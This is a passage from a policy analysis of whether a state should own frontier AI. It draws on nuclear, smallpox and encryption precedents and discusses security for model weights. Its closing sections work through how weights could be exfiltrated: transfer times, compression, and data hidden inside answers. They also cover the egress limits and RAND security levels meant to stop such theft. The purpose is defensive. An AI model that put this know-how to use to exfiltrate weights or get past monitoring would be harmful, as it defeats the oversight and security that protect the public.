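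Public AI already exists on a smaller scale. Schneier and Sanders point to public laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes a study of nine countries by Sitaraman and Karun Parek, who found four common approaches: paying outsiders to provide AI, building networks of collaborators, closely integrating the state with companies, and offering a public option. A public option gives people an alternative to private services without requiring the government to abolish them.

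### Secrecy or open access

The two cases differ on who should be able to use the system. Aschenbrenner wants a few hundred vetted researchers to work on it at a secure site, while Schneier and Sanders want the whole country to use it. A ban on copying would make Schneier and Sanders's plan unworkable if regional utilities ran the models, because each utility would need its own copies. The security case supports strict limits on copies, because each extra copy gives spies another target. But that is a reason to keep copies in guarded facilities, and a state could let allies or contractors hold some if it trusted them to keep the copies secure.

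A government could keep its newest model secret and publish older ones. Aschenbrenner thought that open models a couple of years behind the most advanced ones would help spread the benefits of AI. But it is hard to decide when a model is old enough to publish. A model that can help someone design a biological weapon is still dangerous after its owner builds a better one, so the government would have to test each model before publishing it.

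### Would one project slow the race?

Aschenbrenner assumed that a single national project would have more time to be careful. Hadshar and Davidson examined this assumption in a research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024; updated March 2025). They ask how many projects there should be in the United States and allied countries. This is slightly different from asking who should own them, because several companies could also merge into one private developer. But a state that was the sole owner of frontier AI would run a single project, so most of their analysis applies.

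A single project would face no pressure from domestic rivals to release models early, although teams inside it might still compete with one another. Merging the companies would achieve much less if good regulation would have restrained them anyway.

Merging rival AI companies would also end some useful competition. The companies look for faults in one another's systems, and they publish safety research to appear more responsible. If customers can tell which systems are safe, companies have a reason to make safer ones. Hadshar and Davidson do not know whether this useful competition outweighs the harmful kind, but it makes the present situation less dangerous than it first appears.

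How a single government project would affect the race with China depends largely on the size of the American lead. If the United States is eight months ahead and needs six months to make a new system safe, it can pause and still finish first. If it is only three months ahead, the same pause would let China overtake it. A single project could use the chips of every Western developer, which might speed up its work and lengthen the lead, and that could leave more time for safety later.

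The Chinese government might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more quickly than the United States. It might also try harder to steal the American weights, or try to slow the American project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Any of these could shrink the lead that the American merger was supposed to create.

The American project might also lose speed. A large government project would probably need more approvals than a company does, and with fewer independent teams, fewer people would be trying out new ideas. If the government justifies the project as a way to beat China, its leaders may also find it politically very hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

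Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies. Its effect on the race with China is unclear, but their best guess is that it would intensify that race. Overall, they judge that centralization is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain about this. They also think it is a mistake to be very confident that centralization would be good.

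They list several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be made secure, or regulation of several companies would fail. China might lack the chips to respond. They have not seen a convincing design for a project with reliable limits on its power, but somebody might produce one. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control is below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people in the field think. Someone who thought it was 50 per cent might accept much more concentrated power for a modest improvement in safety.

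In their note, they also dispute Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. They argue that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If selling advanced AI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Like the forecasters of soft nationalization, they think the government can get much of what it wants through contracts and partnerships, without a merger. The continued competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in late 2026 fits this view but does not rule out a later merger.

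### What a single project could do for safety

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how to make a government project safer if one exists, but takes no position on whether a government should create one. She thinks such a project would have one clear advantage over competing companies, which is that it could set a single list of danger signs that require it to stop, without worrying that a less careful American rival would carry on. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

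Her proposal starts with getting warnings to the people in charge. Technical staff would report on a model at regular intervals, whenever they substantially increased the computing power used for training, and whenever the model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

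Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. They would have to justify the halt quickly, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production over a fault. She admits that a saboteur could misuse the power, but thinks that a short unnecessary pause is usually a smaller risk than a missed warning.

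The project would also have fixed checkpoints before and after the main stage of training, before employees began to use the model, and before the model received new permissions, such as access to the internet. At each one, the developers would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a board of technical experts would decide by supermajority. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe. It would have no responsibility for managing the project, and so less reason to understate the risk.

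This procedure is much more careful than any Aschenbrenner described, and it would be slow. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that nobody yet knows how to give convincing evidence of safety for models much more capable than today's. So a project that followed her rules would have to delay AGI until researchers found out how. But a government that had founded the project to win a race would be strongly tempted to ignore the rules. She recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed they had taken excessive risks because they overestimated German progress. She therefore wants the people who assess China's progress to be separate from those who build the AI, who might gain from exaggerating the threat.

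Much of her plan does not need state ownership, because Congress could apply the same danger signs to every American company. Hadshar and Davidson similarly suggest requiring developers to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Still, officials could see everything inside a government project, whereas inspectors of a private company may see only what the company shows them.

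### How states perform as owners

Opponents of public ownership doubt that a state would run such a project well. Thierer quotes reports in which the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, found that state-owned enterprises suffer from political interference, unclear responsibility and inefficiency, and warned that politicians can use them to reward supporters. Thierer expects that if a state owned AI companies, officials would decide which technical ideas to fund and which uses are acceptable. He thinks this would leave less room for the trial and error that produces new ideas.

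R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* describes problems at companies partly owned by governments. Germany kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after selling part of it in 1996. The company then lobbied to protect its old copper network, and Germany fell behind other European countries in broadband. Airbus became a successful rival to Boeing, but its government owners interfered in its decisions. When its A380 airliner ran more than two years late, the leaders of France and Germany negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion on extra shares in the carmaker Renault to defeat the board's proposal on voting rights.

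These cases show that governments interfere in companies they partly own, but not how a government would perform as the only owner of a research project, with no other shareholders to override. R Street, which chose the cases, opposes public ownership. Private telephone companies have also protected old networks, and without a comparison it is hard to know how much of the German delay the state's shares caused. Airbus is evidence on both sides, since Europe might have had no large aircraft maker without public money.

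Sitaraman and Pascal reject the idea that innovation requires companies free from public control. Their example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which paid for the famous research at Bell Labs out of profits that the government regulated. But AT&T was a private company, so the example supports regulation better than it supports state ownership.

Khanna thinks nationalizing the leading developers might produce safer AI, but would very likely also slow its development and make it less capable. Someone who fears AI is advancing too quickly might welcome this. But it is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a slow project would lose the lead it was created to protect.

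### Recruiting and paying the staff

A state project would need many of the engineers the companies now employ. *The government has no business in AI*, by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, points out that the government would be bidding for them against the richest companies in history. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, while leading researchers can earn many times as much, largely in shares. Schneier and Sanders would still bring salaries into line with civil service pay and let anyone dissatisfied go elsewhere.

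How many researchers would leave depends on where they could go. If private laboratories survive, the best-paid researchers will probably join them. If the state closes them all, American researchers could only change profession or move abroad, and the government might try to stop them from taking their knowledge abroad. The security measures Aschenbrenner describes would make recruitment harder still. Few people would choose lower pay and constant monitoring, although some would accept both for a cause they believed in.

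Sitaraman and Pascal think that public-spirited staff would cost less than consultants and would also help the government judge what it buys from companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute cites the disastrous launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, as proof that the government cannot build complex technology. Sitaraman and Pascal blame the failure on the government's reliance on contractors, which left it without enough skilled people of its own.

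Defenders of public ownership can also point to the US national laboratories. Companies, universities and other contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. The department owns the sites and sets the main tasks, while the contractors employ most of the staff, whose pay is not bound by civil-service scales. This arrangement has kept scientists working on secret and dangerous projects for decades. Schneier and Sanders credit American public research institutions with major advances in spaceflight and nuclear power, but they do not compare the cost or speed of this work with what private companies could have achieved.

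The nuclear weapons laboratories are better evidence that a state can own dangerous technology than that it can lead a fast-moving commercial field. When they designed the first nuclear weapons, no private company was selling a similar product or offering their physicists shares. The strict proposal also bars the government from hiring companies as contractors, so to pay more than civil service salaries, it might have to set up a public body with its own pay scale.

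### Owner, customer and regulator

Kalash warns that a government may go easy on a company it partly owns. That concern is stronger when the government owns the whole project. The Energy Department, the military or some new agency would build the system, use it and judge whether it was safe. A failed safety test would delay the government's plans and embarrass its officials.

Money can create the same conflict. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that Norway's government has been slow to act on climate change because it depends on income from the companies it would have to restrain. A state that sold access to its AI could become just as reluctant to withdraw a profitable but risky model. The essay therefore recommends collecting the public's share through taxes, separately from a publicly run AI service. A secret military system would bring in no revenue,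 but generals who relied on it might resist a pause just as strongly.

Private ownership does not remove the problem. Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that officials responsible for a private industry come to confuse the public interest with that of the companies they regulate. Kahn later ran the agency that controlled American airline routes and fares, and concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it. A government that regulates AI companies closely while relying on them for defence could come to protect them in a similar way.

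The usual remedy is to give safety decisions to a separate body, and American nuclear policy offers two models. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board examines the Energy Department's weapons facilities. It has up to five expert members, no more than three from the same party. The department must let them in and answer their recommendations, but it may reject the advice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, can impose binding rules. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to pass a law giving an AI board binding powers.

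Even a board with binding powers needs members who understand frontier models and have no stake in the project it oversees. Today it could recruit them from competing companies and independent testing organizations. If the state became the only developer, most people with recent experience of such models would work for that project.

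## What happened when states monopolized earlier technologies?

From 1946 to 1964 the American government was the sole legal owner of all the fissionable material in the country, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs and reactors. Two other policies come closer to a ban on copying. Since 1983 only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have had official permission to keep the smallpox virus. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and until 2000 American export rules limited the strength of the encryption that companies could sell abroad.

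### The Atomic Energy Act

The US Army directed the building of the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In August 1946 the US Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, gave the whole enterprise to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Its main rules on ownership were:

- The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, including any that somebody might produce later. It had to compensate previous owners.
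- It also owned every plant that could make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Smaller research facilities could stay private.
- Uranium ore could remain in private hands, but anyone who transferred or exported it after mining needed a licence.
- Nobody could make an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorization, and the Commission itself needed the president's consent at least once a year.

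Congress let others hold material that the government owned. The Commission could lend it to researchers and doctors, provided that no borrower received enough for a weapon, and Congress told the Commission to support widespread independent research. The Commission could also hire companies to run its plants. General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, and Union Carbide operated the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. Contractors had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission. Even under this strict ownership law, the government relied on companies, which the full proposal for AI would exclude.

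Congress went further with information, creating a category called restricted data that covered everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. A physicist who worked out a weapon design alone at home would have produced a state secret, and lawyers came to call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to examine people's character and loyalty before they could see the data.

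These rules were hard to enforce against people outside the programme. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the writer had worked from public sources and interviews. Six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case.

### Britain and the Soviet Union

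British scientists had helped build the bomb, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the two countries would go on cooperating after the war. Most members of Congress knew nothing of this agreement. The 1946 Act, which made no exception for Britain, barred the Commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government, and from exchanging information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

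Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. The American cut-off was only one reason, because in December 1945, before the Act passed, the British government had already approved a reactor to make plutonium. But it strengthened the argument that Britain could not rely on Washington, and British scientists had to repeat work that some of them had already done in America. Congress began to relent before the British test. The US Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Commission to share some restricted data with other countries under conditions that included a decision by the president. Close cooperation on weapons resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

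The Act did little to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, because spies had already delivered the most important secrets. Two physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, one of the most closely guarded places in the country, independently passed information to Soviet intelligence. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team, gave a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and Theodore Hall, a young American, provided similar information. The bombing of Hiroshima had also shown that a bomb was possible, and within days the US government published a long account of the project's general methods.

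The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The bomb closely followed the American design. In July the CIA had estimated that a Soviet bomb was possible by mid-1950 at the earliest and most likely in mid-1953. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. It could not save more because Soviet engineers were also short of uranium and had to build reactors to make plutonium and plants to extract it. They relied at first on more than 100 tonnes of uranium that Soviet teams had found in occupied Germany.

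Within a week, an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

### Letting companies back in

The US government kept ownership of nuclear material after it lost its monopoly on the bomb. In 1954 Congress rewrote the law to let companies build and run reactors under licence, but the government still held title to the fissionable material, so an electricity company that owned a reactor had to lease its fuel.

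Congress ended this arrangement ten years later. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Lyndon Johnson (1964) attributed the change to the progress of civilian nuclear power. The US Congress's *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) preserved the government's powers to regulate the material and control its export. After a transition period, private ownership of power-reactor fuel became mandatory in 1973.

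The US government's early monopoly on nuclear technology may have slowed civilian nuclear power. Under the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, the Atomic Energy Commission had to report to Congress through the president, then wait 90 days with Congress in session, before it could license a commercial use. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957, after the Soviet Union and Britain had opened theirs. But the Soviet and British stations were also state projects, so government ownership alone does not explain the American delay.

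The government still owns every American nuclear weapon. Congress gave up government ownership of nuclear fuel because it could regulate power stations through licences and inspections, but it saw no need to give up the weapons. A government might similarly own the most dangerous AI models and license the rest. That division is harder to make with AI because reactors and bombs are different objects, while the same model can help one user repair software and another attack it.

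The Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to both promote nuclear power and judge whether the plants were safe. Critics expect the same kind of conflict of interest in a state AI project. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Two freezers for smallpox

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) ended its natural spread in 1977. The next year a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. Many laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over, and by the end of 1983 only two official collections remained. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other has been at VECTOR, a Russian state research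 centre near Novosibirsk, since 1994.

Under the rules in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), scientists may work with the live virus only in the high-security laboratories of these two institutions, and only with WHO's permission. No other laboratory may hold more than 20 per cent of the virus's DNA. WHO forbids everyone, including the two repositories, to alter the virus genetically or try to produce live virus from DNA. These limits are recommendations that each country is supposed to write into its own laws or guidelines.

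WHO is meant to inspect each repository every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to the Russian site between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap that includes the Covid pandemic. On its latest visit to Atlanta, in April and May 2026, WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction. The United States had left WHO three months earlier, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). In a letter on Senator Tim Kaine's website, a group of US senators (2026) warned the health secretary and the secretary of state that leaving increased the biosecurity risk to Americans, but the withdrawal has not stopped the inspections so far.

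Inspecting a repository reveals little about what its owner does elsewhere. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme had produced smallpox for use as a weapon. If so, one of the virus's two official custodians was secretly preparing to use it.

Even an honest owner can lose track of a copy. In June 2014 somebody found 16 vials in an American government facility that was not one of the smallpox repositories. They had been there for decades. According to WHO, six contained live smallpox virus, and the samples included one unknown strain. Officials destroyed the samples in front of witnesses after the analysis was complete.

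WHO's member states never meant the two collections to be permanent. In 1996 they agreed that the repositories should destroy their stocks in 1999, but they have postponed this ever since, mainly to allow research. In 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought that scientists no longer needed live virus for vaccines, apart from studies already approved, but still needed it to develop a second antiviral drug. The United States had approved the first that July. In 2024 the member states again endorsed keeping the virus, and WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* puts the next review in 2029 or sooner.

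Destroying the remaining smallpox stocks has also become less useful, because scientists can now rebuild some viruses from their genetic sequences. The Scientist reported in 2014 that Inger Damon of the CDC and two colleagues considered this a reason to continue vaccine research with the live virus. In January 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published an account of how they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people, without using a sample of the virus. According to Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, they started from the published sequence of a virus taken from a Mongolian horse in 1976. Tonix, an American company that wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine, provided modest funding.

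Experts had thought that poxviruses were too large and complex to build from synthetic DNA, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026). In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argued that publishing the horsepox work lowered the technical barriers to making smallpox and that the benefits did not justify this. Koblentz also found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. There is no public evidence that anyone has made smallpox from sequence data, but guarding the two official stocks of the virus no longer rules it out. The American government and the companies that make DNA to order began to consider stronger checks on what customers buy.

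### Encryption and export law

Until the 1970s, most serious work on encryption took place inside governments, but secrecy did not stop other people from making the same discoveries. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept his work within the intelligence world until 1997, but by 1977 three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had invented and announced essentially the same method.

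The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading. It could not stop Americans from using encryption at home, so officials relied mainly on export law. They classified encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is a secret number, and an eavesdropper can try every possible one until the message makes sense. Forty bits allow 2^40 keys, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days using the computers at his institute. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken him 2^88 times as long, far longer than the age of the universe.

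In 1993 the Clinton administration also proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but leave the government a way to listen. Two federal agencies would each hold half of a spare key for every chip, and investigators with legal authority could ask for both halves. Few customers wanted a telephone whose calls the government could decrypt. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could get the strong encryption while blocking the government's access, and the plan soon failed.

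In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies quickly appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case without charges. His supporters also printed the program's source code, the text programmers write, as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so volunteers in Europe could legally scan the pages and rebuild the program.

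Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995. He wanted to publish an encryption program and argued that making him register it as a weapon violated his right to free speech. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* covers eight years of the case. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code counts as speech, and later that year that the licensing system was unconstitutional. Just before the second ruling, the government had moved regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Patel struck down Commerce's rules too in 1997, and an appeals court agreed with her in May 1999.

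The appeals court later withdrew its decision in order to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first. Bernstein thought the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 Patel held that he no longer had standing to sue. In a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

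In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption with keys of any length to foreign individuals and businesses after a technical review. Anyone could put freely available source code on the internet if they told the bureau where it was. The rule also let American companies share encryption technology with their foreign employees without a review. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did the opposite, cutting off the company's own foreign staff.

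The ban on exports to seven countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism stayed in place, and most sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. Later in 2000, a second rule from the Bureau of Export Administration removed the distinction between government and private buyers in the European Union and eight other countries.

Export limits on encryption, which were meant to keep foreigners' messages readable, still left Americans exposed 15 years after the government dropped them. Many websites and browsers had continued to support the weak export versions, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern software into using them.

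### How similar are model weights?

The table compares the three technologies with the weights of a frontier model.

| | Atomic bomb | Smallpox virus | Strong encryption | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a copy | High, because each bomb needs its own fissionable material | Low for a suitable laboratory that has a sample | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Scarce physical ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium | A sample, though synthesis has weakened this barrier | None | None for storing a copy, but many advanced chips for running it |
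| Can outsiders detect possession? | Often, from large plants and test explosions | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely for a stored file, more easily for a large data centre |
| Can others rebuild it? | Yes, with a large industrial effort | Probably, in view of the horsepox work | Yes, from published descriptions | Yes, with enough chips, money and skill |
| How long did the monopoly last? | Four years for the American bomb, 18 for government title to the material | More than 40 years for the two official collections | About four years for Cocks's method, while strict export limits lasted until 2000 | No state has one |

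The atomic bomb is a misleading precedent for the theft of an AI system. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, and Soviet engineers then spent four years producing the material and building the bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. Secrecy therefore matters more for weights than it did for the bomb's design, and a single leak would harm the owner more.

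Owning a model's weights also differs from owning plutonium, because weights can be copied without anything going missing. The Commission could weigh its plutonium and notice a loss, but a government could not detect a copy by checking its own file. Chips are more like uranium because they are physical, scarce and hard to make, so a law closely modelled on the 1946 Act would put the largest data centres in public ownership instead of the weights. But the government had created and paid for the industry that Congress was dealing with in 1946. Private companies and their investors built today's data centres, and the same chips have many harmless uses.

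Smallpox is the most encouraging case for people who want to restrict copying, but it was also the easiest technology to restrict. The virus has almost no commercial value, and a country that releases it can't keep it from infecting its own people, so most governments lost very little by giving up their samples. A frontier AI model is useful to its owner every day, and a government without one would have a strong reason to get one. The owner of the best model also has to keep training new ones, whereas stored smallpox samples don't go out of date. The forgotten vials of 2014 are a closer parallel, since an old disk in a cupboard could hold a working model that no inspector knows about.

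Encryption is most like model weights in how easily it can be copied. The biggest difference is that a good programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, while few organizations can afford to develop a leading AI model. The failure of the export rules is strong evidence that a government cannot recall an idea after publication, but weaker evidence that it cannot contain a file that has never left its owner's computers. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, so its spread brought large benefits and less danger than the spread of a model that can plan attacks would.

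The free-speech argument may not apply to model weights either. Patel treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain their ideas to one another. Nobody can read weights that way, and a court could decide that publishing them is closer to distributing a machine.

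## Can copying be forbidden in practice?

A state that guarded a new model's weights from the start would have a better chance of containing them than the American government had with encryption. But it could not run the model under a total ban on copying, because running it loads a copy of the weights into the chips.

Mistral Large 4, a French model with about a trillion weights, has been free to download since 29 October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the examples in its documentation use eight graphics processors. An operator with too many users for those eight chips has to load another copy of the weights onto more chips. Training produces copies as well. Developers usually put a copy on each of many groups of chips, train each copy on different data and then combine the results. They also save the unfinished model at regular intervals, so that a chip failure doesn't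 lose weeks of work, and they need a backup of the finished model.

### Three narrower rules

A workable law would have to forbid something narrower. It could take one of three forms:

- No copies outside state custody. The state may make as many copies as it wants in its own facilities.
- A cap on instances. The law also limits how many copies run at the same time.
- A single instance. Only one copy may run, and in the strictest version there is no backup.

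The custody rule burdens the state least. Officials can use the system as much as their chips allow, and the state can keep backups in several places. The burden falls mainly on outsiders. An allied army or a public hospital could not hold its own copy, although the state could let it send requests to the government's servers.

A cap on instances is meant instead to limit how much work the system can do at once. But the number of instances is a poor measure of that, because one instance can answer many people at once. In December 2025 NVIDIA, which makes the chips, published figures for an earlier model, Mistral Large 3. For each megawatt of electricity, NVIDIA's best system produced more than 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per second while giving each user 40 tokens per second, which is enough for 125,000 simultaneous users. A rack of 72 such chips draws very roughly an eighth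 of a megawatt, so one instance that filled a rack could serve about 15,000 people. A government could, up to a point, evade a cap of ten instances by spreading each one over more chips. A cap on chips or electricity would be harder to evade and easier to check.

Any such cap forces officials to decide who waits. Capacity for fifteen thousand users can run out with far fewer people, because an analyst who sets 50 automated assistants to work on a problem uses as much capacity as 50 people. Demand would also peak in an emergency, when delays do the most harm.

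The single-instance rule has the most serious drawbacks. One power failure or faulty update would stop the system for everybody. Engineers could not try out a repair on a second copy, and safety testers would compete with users for time on the system. A foreign enemy would need to hit only one building, and if there were no backup, the loss would be permanent. If, for example, each site had a 2 per cent chance of destruction each year, keeping a copy at a second site that fails independently would cut the annual risk of losing the model from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent. The second copy could be an encrypted backup that nobody runs, with the key shared among several institutions. Forbidding even that makes sense only if the owner would rather lose the system than risk anyone else having it.

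The most sensible reading of the ban is therefore the custody rule, perhaps with a limit on chips. The state would then have to keep every copy in its own facilities.

### How long a theft would take

A model's weights are much larger than its written answers, so a defender can limit outgoing data enough to slow the theft of the weights while still letting answers through. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the size of Mistral Large 4, fill 1.05 terabytes. A line that carries one billion bits per second can move them in about 2.3 hours. If hardware at the edge of the site lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same transfer takes 105 days, which gives the guards much more time to notice it.

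A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the file first. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* lists the sizes of several compressed versions already in circulation.

| Version of the model | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 gigabytes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 1,050 GB | 2.3 hours | 105 days |
| Official four-bit version | about 610 GB | 1.4 hours | 61 days |
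| Smallest version by Unsloth, another developer | 233 GB | 31 minutes | 23 days |

Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the smallest versions lose, but a thief may accept some loss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that thieves could compress weights to about one bit per parameter and then retrain the model. For this model that would mean 131 gigabytes and 13 days. A defender should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest useful version rather than the original file.

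A limit on outgoing data works however the intruder got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) recommends a rate that permits regular backups but makes unauthorized copying slow enough for staff to detect and stop it. Anthropic already limits outgoing data in this way, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

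That paper also recommends a rule that no message may leave the server unless it answers one that came in. A thief would then have to hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers. If the hidden data made up 1 per cent of a 10-gigabyte allowance, stealing the full file would take almost 29 years.

How much this limit restricts legitimate users depends on how many there are. At six bytes a word, 10 gigabytes hold about 1.7 billion words. A hundred thousand officials who each received 5,000 words a day would use only 3 gigabytes. But at NVIDIA's rate, one megawatt of chips running at full capacity would produce 10 gigabytes of text in about seven and a half minutes. Even if compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, the day's allowance would last 75 minutes. A strict limit therefore suits a secret government system far better than the public utilities that Schneier and Sanders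 want.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a compromise for systems with many users. The most capable model would operate under a very strict limit and give only brief answers to questions from a weaker model. The weaker model would write the full text for the user under a looser limit. A thief could then steal the weaker model fairly quickly, but not the stronger one.

None of these limits would stop someone from walking out with a copy on a disk. A state that relied on them would also have to control who entered the building and what they carried.

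### The five security levels

The usual scale for this kind of protection comes from the American research organization RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, security companies and AI developers. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to armed break-ins, and defined five levels of security by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the defences |
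|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
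| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

RAND's analysis gives some support to a ban on copying. A developer that protects its main servers well can still lose the model through a forgotten copy elsewhere, so RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. This supports keeping few copies in known places, but does not require limiting them to one.

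The experts agreed much less about the upper security levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. Some wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. Some called limits on outgoing data extremely useful and nearly painless, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic above suggests that the harm depends heavily on whether the system serves a ministry or the public.

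In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 because too few suitable products existed. It expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

### What has changed since 2024

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft design for SL5, but nobody has shown a working example. A non-profit task force published the first version in March. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attack equivalent to the work of 1,000 highly skilled people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

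The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. It contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and run only approved programs. Each enclave stays within one building, and hardware at its edge limits how much data can leave. Anything larger must travel on an encrypted disk. The network may cover several sites, so even this strict design permits more than one copy.

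The limit on outgoing data would make it harder to train a successor. Developers increasingly want to spread large training runs over several data centres, which have to exchange huge amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules might make this impossible, and speculate that developers could instead carry updates between sites on disk once a day. A state that adopted the design might protect its present model well but fall behind in developing the next one. It could avoid the problem by building one enormous data centre, but that would be an obvious target for sabotage.

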